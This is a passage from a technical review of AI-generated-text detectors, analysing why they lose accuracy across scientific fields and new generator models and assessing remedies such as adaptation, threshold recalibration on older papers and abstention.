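Here h is the trained detector, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its errors on the source and target fields, meaning the share of texts it misclassifies in each. The other two terms depend on H, the set of all detectors that training could have produced, such as RoBERTa with every possible setting of its parameters.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much more often two detectors can disagree in one field than in the other. Any two detectors in H give different verdicts on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single detector in H can achieve.

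The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the detector with the lowest combined error. On target texts, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target texts exceeds their rate on source texts by at most half the divergence. On source texts, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives the bound.

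Suppose a detector trained on physics has a source error of 1%, λ is 2%, and the pair of detectors whose disagreement differs most between the two fields agrees on all physics abstracts but disagrees on 30% of biomedical ones. The divergence is then 0.6, and the bound is 1% + 30% + 2% = 33%. The detector's actual error on biomedicine could be as high as 33%, or as low as 1% if training happened to find a detector that also works well there.

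Chance differences between training runs can strongly affect how well a detector works in a new language. In the multilingual tests on M4, five training runs on the same Indonesian texts produced detectors that all did well on Indonesian but varied widely on English, so some of them must have disagreed on a large share of the English texts.

When the source error, the divergence and λ are all small, the bound guarantees a low target error. When the divergence or λ is large, the target error may be high, but need not be. For scientific fields, the divergence is likely to be very large. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a simpler version of it from unlabelled text by training a classifier to tell the two fields apart. If that classifier wrongly assigns 1% of the texts from each field, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.96. The bound includes half of this, 0.98, so it would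 not rule out the detector misclassifying almost every text.

Vocabulary alone probably separates physics from biomedicine about that well. It would also separate many of the texts in MGT-Academic's subject groups, yet RoBERTa usually transferred between those groups with hardly any loss. The divergence counts every way detectors could disagree, including topic differences that a good detector ignores.

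The other terms are no easier to use. Nobody can calculate λ without labelled target texts. It is large when no detector can suit both fields, for instance if the training data label machine translations as machine-written and the journal counts them as the author's own work. Estimating the divergence from m texts per field also adds a margin for sampling error:

4 × √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

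Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the detectors in H can be, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With any realistic number of texts, this margin is likely to be far above 1 for a network with more than 100 million parameters.

### Many kinds of detector on two collections

The bound depends on the set of possible detectors, so different kinds of detector may lose different amounts on the same texts. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared many kinds on two collections of answers to questions. ChatGPT wrote the machine answers in HC3, and Mistral-7B wrote those in ELI5, whose questions come from a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers matched human and machine answers in length to within 20%, to keep detectors from relying on length. The table shows AUROC.

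| Detector | HC3, trained on HC3 | HC3, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | .999 | .966 | 1.000 | .974 |
| ELECTRA | .997 | .932 | .998 | .960 |
| DeBERTa | .991 | .889 | .953 | .876 |
| Small neural network for short word sequences | 1.000 | .843 | .998 | .830 |
| XGBoost, over 60 features | 1.000 | .904 | .997 | .863 |
| Random forest, 22 features | .977 | .634 | .962 | .783 |

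Baidya and colleagues summarize the losses as 5 to 30 points in every family of detectors, but their results range more widely. RoBERTa lost about 3 points in each direction, while the random forest lost 34 on HC3. A zero-shot detector that used only perplexity under the smallest GPT-2 scored .910 on HC3 and .907 on ELI5, well below the best detectors on familiar texts but above several of them on the other collection.

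RoBERTa's AUROC fell only slightly, but its false positive rate rose sharply. On ELI5, it wrongly flagged about 7% of human answers after training on ELI5 and about 41% after training on HC3. These rates can be calculated from its accuracy because it caught practically all the machine answers in both cases. DeBERTa wrongly flagged about 85% of human answers after training on HC3 and about 44% even after training on ELI5, so its threshold was badly placed even on familiar texts.

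It is not clear what about the ELI5 answers caused this. The change from ChatGPT to Mistral can't explain it, because false positives depend only on human texts. A new subject or genre is also an unlikely cause, because 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit community. RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 6% of all human answers in HC3, which would be only about 9% of the Reddit answers even if every error was on a Reddit answer.

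The two collections may store text differently. Their texts may also differ in length, because Mistral's answers had a limit of 150 tokens and the researchers matched the human answers to them. Either difference would seem small to a human reader.

Baidya and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on HC3 on five unfamiliar generators, using 200 answers from each generator per collection. RoBERTa's AUROC on HC3 questions was at least .976 for all five. On ELI5 questions, it fell by more than .11 for one of them, a small Qwen model, to .858. They conclude that a change of domain is the main obstacle, although most of the human answers in both collections come from the same website.

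### A new generator in the same journal

Nakajima and Mizuno varied the generator and kept the journal, language and original abstracts the same. They used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released from June 2023 to August 2026. Using the same prompts, each model condensed an abstract into bullet points and then expanded these into a new abstract.

Detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier models usually worked on its next one, but their detection rates collapsed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. The drop on Muse-Glimmer was especially abrupt, since such detectors had caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model tested just before it. The thresholds came from human abstracts in the same journal, so a shift in the scores of human text could not have caused either drop. The table shows how many rewrites the detectors caught when Nakajima and Mizuno allowed more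 or fewer false positives.

| False positive rate | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 57.9% | 14.0% |

Lowering the threshold catches many of the GPT-5 rewrites that the detectors missed, so the detectors still partly separated those rewrites from human text. It catches few of the missed Muse-Glimmer rewrites, and most of that model's rewrites scored like human abstracts.

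When a detector was trained on one model version and tested on another, its accuracy depended more on how close in time the two versions were than on which company made them. A detector trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time, whereas the one trained on GPT-4 failed on OpenAI's later models. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also failed on older text, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

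To see whether vocabulary could explain this pattern, Nakajima and Mizuno calculated how often each version used every word across all its rewrites. They then measured the distance between two versions' word frequencies, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

P and Q are the word frequencies in the two versions, and M is their average. D(P, M) is the sum, over all words, of P(word) × log₂(P(word) / M(word)). It is 0 when the two versions use every word at the same rate and 1 when they have no words in common. Suppose the versions use only the words "show" and "reveal", and "show" makes up 75% of one and 25% of the other. M is then 50% for each word, and D(P, M) is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19.

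Across the 253 possible pairs of versions, detection rates tended to be lower when the two versions were farther apart. Each pair's rate was averaged over training on either version and testing on the other. The rank correlation between distance and detection rate was −0.85, or −0.80 after adjusting for release date, vendor and length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions farthest from their nearest predecessor by the same vendor.

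Nakajima and Mizuno note that this doesn't prove vocabulary causes the failures. But the pattern also held with other methods. A simpler detector, trained on earlier versions and using only the words in each sentence, caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. With two other rewriting prompts, the correlations were −0.66 and −0.73.

Two people compared a sample of rewrites with the original abstracts and found that Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 of 40 abstracts, while GPT-5 did so in only 7. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 of 40, and Maverick in none. A detector trained on Maverick's text could learn to treat a lack of "we" as a sign of machine writing, which would help little in detecting GPT-5's text.

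Muse-Glimmer's rewrites also stayed close to the originals. They kept 90.4% of the originals' numbers on average, the highest share of any version, and were among the most similar in meaning. That may have left detectors with fewer differences to find.

Pangram missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but only 6.5% of GPT-5's, the lowest share for any version. At the time of the test, Muse-Glimmer was a month or two old, while GPT-5 had been available for about a year, so Pangram had probably trained on GPT-5's text. Across all 23 versions, however, Pangram's miss rate had no clear relationship to release date.

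### From a new generator to a new field

A change of field is likely to cause different errors from a change of generator. In the PNAS tests, the human abstracts always came from the same journal, so the false positive rate stayed near 1% and almost all the new errors were missed machine texts. In a new field, the human texts change too, so false positives can also rise, as they did for Wikipedia's authors. A threshold set on one journal's human abstracts therefore doesn't protect authors in another journal from being wrongly flagged.

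The detectors did very well on every familiar model and very badly on the next new one, so their earlier accuracy gave no sign that they would fail. The same problem probably occurs across fields, and a detector's high accuracy in physics is little guide to how it will do in theology.

The vocabulary distance is harder to apply across fields. All 23 versions rewrote the same papers, so differences in topic largely canceled out and the distance mainly reflected differences in the models' word choices. A distance between immunology and international trade would mostly reflect words such as "Treg" and "antidumping", which human and machine authors both use, so it could be large even if a detector trained in one field worked perfectly in the other. A more useful measure might compare which words machines overuse relative to human authors in each field, but it would require machine-written text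 from both.

Other measures of distance have given mixed results. In the citation experiments, classifiers did worse when the embeddings of the training and test fields were farther apart. Baidya and colleagues expected detector performance to drop more on generators whose text embeddings were farther from ChatGPT's, but they found a weak tendency the other way, with rank correlations from −0.30 to −0.44. They compared only five generators, and most of the drops were small, so this is weak evidence against using distance to predict when a detector will do worse.

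In their paper and its supplement, Nakajima and Mizuno report results by discipline only for Pangram, not for the detectors they trained, which all learned from a mixture of health, life, physical and social sciences. Their data could still be used to test a change of field directly, because they include 1,000 abstracts from each of these four groups and rewrites by every model. A detector trained on one model's life-science rewrites could be tested on the same model's social-science rewrites, with the journal, prompt and generator held constant.

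## Attempts to make detectors hold across fields

Researchers proposed many remedies for domain shift in 2025 and 2026, but hardly any tested them on a new scientific field. A convincing test would use a field that was absent from the training data, set the detection threshold beforehand, and report false positives on human-written papers for each field. None of the methods below was tested under all three conditions.

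### An ordinary detector on new kinds of text

New detectors can look better than they are when their developers compare them with weak alternatives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way on four published datasets, and it roughly matched or beat the best detector reported for each. On Yu and colleagues' dataset of peer reviews, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, RoBERTa caught all of the reviews written by GPT-4o, while Yu and colleagues' method caught 63.5%. But RoBERTa had trained on similar reviews, whereas Yu and colleagues' method used them only to set a threshold.

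RoBERTa did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. The MAGE dataset contains ten kinds, including news, restaurant reviews and scientific writing, with machine versions by 27 models. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, for each kind in turn, without changing the generators. AUROC averaged .934, but RoBERTa gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human test texts (60.4%) a probability of .95 or more of being machine-written. Nearly all the confident errors were false positives.

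Much of the problem was that RoBERTa's scores had shifted on the new kinds of text. When the threshold for each kind was set so that only 1% of its human texts exceeded it, RoBERTa still caught 58.8% of the machine texts on average and 72.0% of the scientific ones, compared with 80.1% on familiar MAGE text. However, setting these thresholds required the test labels, and each kind had at most 500 human texts, so 1% is at most five texts. Shen and colleagues don't report how many human scientific texts RoBERTa would flag at a threshold fixed in advance.

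More varied training data did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on three of the datasets and tested them on the fourth. The best of these detectors had an AUROC of .828 on FAID, which consists of student theses and paper abstracts, while a detector trained on only one other dataset had an AUROC of .920. Even that detector caught only 4.2% of FAID's machine text at a false positive rate of 1%.

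### Adapting with twenty labelled texts

Rodriguez and colleagues needed a few hundred labelled texts from the target domain to adapt their detectors. Shen and colleagues tried using only ten human and ten machine texts. They added small trainable parts, called adapters, to RoBERTa and froze most of the rest. They then trained the detector to adapt to new kinds of text. In each round, they took twenty labelled texts from a familiar source, adjusted the adapters in three small steps, and measured the error on other texts from that source. They then changed the adapters' starting point so that later adjustments would work better. After 2,000 rounds, they made the same three-step adjustment using twenty texts of the new kind.

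At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised average recall from 58.8% to 62.5%, but on scientific text it lowered recall from 72.0% to 69.4%. Combining the adapted detector with the original one worked better, at 69.0% on average and 76.8% on scientific text. The combined score is

p = w × p(original) + (1 − w) × p(adapted), where w = 2 × |p(original) − 0.5|

The original detector's score therefore gets more weight when it is extreme, even if it is wrong. If the original detector gives a human text a score of .95, w is .9, and the combined score is at least .9 × .95 = .855 whatever the adapted detector's score. At a threshold of 0.5, the combination would still flag the 60.4% of human texts that the original detector scored close to 1. The combination ranks texts better, but a publisher would still have to find a new threshold for each field.

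### Features meant to survive a change of field

Another approach gives a detector measurements that should mean the same thing in every field. The detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) combines DeBERTa with 30 such measurements, including readability, variety of vocabulary and perplexity. A small network sets the weight of each measurement for each text. The researchers trained the detector on human and ChatGPT answers to questions, along with paraphrases, summaries and translations. They chose a threshold of 0.60 using held-out texts of the same kinds and kept it for every later test.

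On familiar questions and answers, the detector recognised 99.4% of human texts as human. On 469,008 paragraphs from arXiv papers written before 2022, it recognised only 75.57%, so it wrongly flagged about 115,000 paragraphs. It caught all of GPT-3.5's academic texts and 93.25% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. A journal could hardly use a detector that flags a quarter of human paragraphs, though the paper describes these results as evidence of robust generalization. This is still the most informative of these tests, because scientific papers were new to the detector and the threshold was fixed. The results are not broken down by scientific field.

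The added features helped somewhat, raising BERT's balanced accuracy from 69.4% to 75.6% on M4's arXiv abstracts and from 74.9% to 76.3% on peer reviews. But RoBERTa without them reached 92.3% on the abstracts and flagged none of the human ones as machine-generated. It did badly elsewhere, flagging about half of the human Wikipedia articles. Most of the 30 features may also be unnecessary. With only the readability measurements, the DeBERTa detector had the same average accuracy on M4 as with all 30, and it recognised 89.8% of human texts instead of about 80%.

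In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) proposes a way to choose features for an entry in PAN, an annual series of text analysis competitions. A feature can only help in a new field if it occurs there. In one PAN task, entrants had to determine whether a person or a machine had solved a problem. A "Final Answer" marker appeared in 93.6% of the training texts but none of the test texts. All the training problems were mathematical, while 84% of the test problems came from other subjects, mostly business.

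Condrey removed markers of this kind and added measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once. These can be calculated for any text, but they did very little to help separate human from machine writing in the new subjects. They raised F1 by .172 on held-out mathematics, to .886, but by only .009 on the test, to .690.

Condrey's final system for this task had two Claude models read each solution and used their verdict when they agreed. It won with a score of .850. General-purpose models still aren't safe judges of papers, since GPT-5 Nano flagged nearly half of the old abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test as machine-generated.

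Condrey combined 44 features with DeBERTa and a third classifier for PAN's main detection task. The best of 11 configurations came seventh on the 2026 test with an AUROC of .891, compared with .979 on the previous year's test. The 2026 test contained no scientific papers, and Condrey reports no false positive rates.

### Sci-SpanDet's eight disciplines

*Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (Yin and Wang, 2025) presents Sci-SpanDet, a detector built specifically for papers that marks the passages a model has written or rewritten. It starts from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, and learns to distinguish human from machine writing within each section of a paper, so that it doesn't mistake the style of a methods section for a sign of AI.

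The F1 of Yin and Wang's detector varied little between disciplines, from 79.5 in philosophy to 81.4 in fundamental science. It varied more between sections of a paper, with 78.8 for methods and 83.2 for introductions. But Yin and Wang describe no test in which they left a discipline out of training. The scores therefore show that one detector can work about equally well in eight fields it has trained on, but they are little evidence of how well it would work in a new field.

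They also give no false positive rate for any discipline. If half the texts were human-written and precision equalled recall, a detector with an F1 of 80 would wrongly flag 20% of the human-written texts. A final step uses held-out data to adjust the detector's confidence scores, to make thresholds easier to carry over. But it applies one setting to all texts, so it can't correct scores that are too high in a single field.

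Sci-SpanDet's lead over other detectors may be smaller than it looks. Yin and Wang report an F1 of 55.5 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, below the 66.7 that a detector would score on a balanced test by flagging every text. Lightly rewritten papers are hard to detect, but given Shen and colleagues' results, Yin and Wang may not have trained RoBERTa well.

### Adapting to unlabelled submissions

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, adapt a detector to the texts it has to judge, without anyone labelling them. Their method, a form of test-time adaptation, relies on machine texts in a large batch resembling one another. It works as follows:

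1. The user collects texts known to be human and a batch of unlabelled submissions.
2. A classifier, here DistilBERT, learns to tell the known human texts from the batch.
3. The method estimates how much of the batch is human. Suppose 80% of known human texts score above some high value, but only 20% of the batch does. If almost no machine text scores that high, about 20/80, or 25%, of the batch is human.
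4. It sets aside the 25% of the batch that looks most human, treats the rest as machine-written, and trains the classifier again. It then repeats the last two steps.
5. The finished classifier judges new texts from the same source, with a threshold of 0.5.

In theory, the aim is to label as little of the batch human as possible while still labelling every known human text human. If 40% of the batch is human and resembles the known human texts, the classifier can't label less than 40% human without also mislabelling some of the known texts. It reaches 40% only by labelling all the machine texts correctly.

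Most of the tests used sentences from arXiv abstracts and varied the machine text rather than the field. Ren and colleagues generated abstracts with a prompt designed to evade Pangram, which caught 27.0% of them, while the adapted detector caught 93.3% of the sentences.

The method's main assumption may fail in a new field. If the known human texts are physics abstracts and the batch comes from theology, the classifier can most easily label few batch texts human by learning to tell physics from theology. It would then flag every theology text, including those written by people. To avoid this, the user needs known human texts from the target field.

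A variant starts instead from known machine texts, which a user can produce for any field by having language models rewrite papers from that field. Ren and colleagues tested it on changes in human writing over time. An ordinary detector trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 85.9% of that year's human sentences but only 73.4% of those from 2020. The adapted detector recognised 90.2% and 89.8% respectively, so it still wrongly flagged about one human sentence in ten, and it was worse at catching machine text.

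The paper's only test of a new kind of text used five pairs of genres from RAID. Adaptation raised AUROC from .71 to .86 when moving from abstracts to news, and from .80 to .93 when moving from books to abstracts. The paper describes the unlabelled batch as a mixture of human text from the old genre and machine text from the new one. A real batch would contain human text from the new genre, so these gains may not carry over to a journal.

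A journal also needs enough submissions to form a batch. In the main experiments, at least half of the batch was machine-written, although a supplementary test suggests the method can work with much less machine text. The verdict on one author's paper would depend partly on what other authors had submitted, which could be hard to defend in an appeal.

### Resetting the threshold on older papers

If a detector's scores shift in a new field, a publisher can reset the threshold without retraining the detector. The publisher runs it on papers from that field that appeared before ChatGPT and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. This requires no machine-generated text or expert labelling. Default thresholds are a poor substitute. *Who Writes What* (2025) repeats a comparison from RAID in which, at a threshold of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 23.2% of human texts and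 Binoculars flagged none.

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) compare each new text with m human reference texts. They count how many reference texts score at least as high as the new text, add 1, and divide by m + 1. They flag the text if the result is at most .01. This method is mathematically guaranteed to wrongly flag at most 1% of new human texts on average, as long as those texts come from the same pool as the reference texts. It needs at least 99 reference texts to flag anything, because the smallest possible result is 1/(m + 1).

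Setting a reliable threshold takes far more than 99 human-written papers. The table shows the range of actual false positive rates compatible with a detector flagging exactly 1% of a sample of such papers.

| Human papers tested | Papers flagged | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
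| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

For a margin of about half a percentage point either way, the number of papers is

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500

Each field needs 1,500 human texts to set a new threshold, and a second sample to check it properly. Janga and Zhan's simulations agree with the table. Thresholds set on 100 human texts for a 1% false positive rate produced actual rates from 0.02% to 3.71%, and with 1,000 texts the range was 0.52% to 1.78%. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets a threshold only where the expected number of false positives is at least 25, which takes 2,500 human texts for a 1% rate.

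Pooling fields to reach these numbers can hide differences in their false positive rates. On 50-token passages, one of Janga and Zhan's pooled thresholds, meant to flag 5% of human texts, flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of news texts. *NormDetect* (2026) guards against this on web platforms by checking each section of a site separately. A detector passes only if the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is at most 1% in every section. By that standard, a field with 1,000 human papers could have at most four false positives.

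The reference texts must also match the new ones in length. When a detector averages a score over tokens, the average has more random variation in short texts. Janga and Zhan show that if the average human score doesn't depend on length, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate has a 12.2% rate on texts a quarter as long. In their tests, a Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token human passages flagged 16.7% of 50-token ones. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) therefore sets a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

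Old papers are an imperfect guide to how people write now. The drop that Ren and colleagues found between 2010 and 2020 suggests using the most recent papers that were certainly written by people. If a commercial detector was trained on those papers, the new threshold may also be too low.

Changing the threshold doesn't fix every detector. One detector caught 4.2% of FAID's machine text even with the best threshold for a 1% false positive rate. A journal that tests a detector only on human papers would not find out how much machine text it misses.

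### Declining to judge

A detector can also withhold a verdict, most simply when its score is close to the threshold, as Condrey's system does. This would prevent few errors in a new field, where detectors often give extreme scores to texts they misclassify. In Shen and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, only 0.6% of RoBERTa's scores lay between .05 and .95, so abstaining in that range would have removed hardly any false positives.

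Abstaining on every text from an unfamiliar field would prevent those errors, but it would also discard many correct verdicts, such as most of RoBERTa's in MGT-Academic.

Janga and Zhan instead decide whether to give a verdict based on how much machine text the detector catches. They group texts by length, use human texts to set a threshold for each length, and measure recall on machine texts. If even the upper confidence limit on recall is below a chosen minimum, the system gives no verdict at that length. They tested three zero-shot detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, allowing 5% false positives. With a minimum recall of 80%, the system abstained every time. With a minimum of 50%, it gave verdicts only for Binoculars at 200 tokens, where recall was 59.1%.

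A journal could apply the same rule to each field. It would reset the detector's threshold using older human-written papers, have current language models rewrite other older papers, and stop using the detector in any field where it caught too few of the rewrites. Nobody appears to have tested this. The journal would have to check recall again for each major new model. Small fields may not have 1,500 suitable older papers, and their submissions would then go unscreened.
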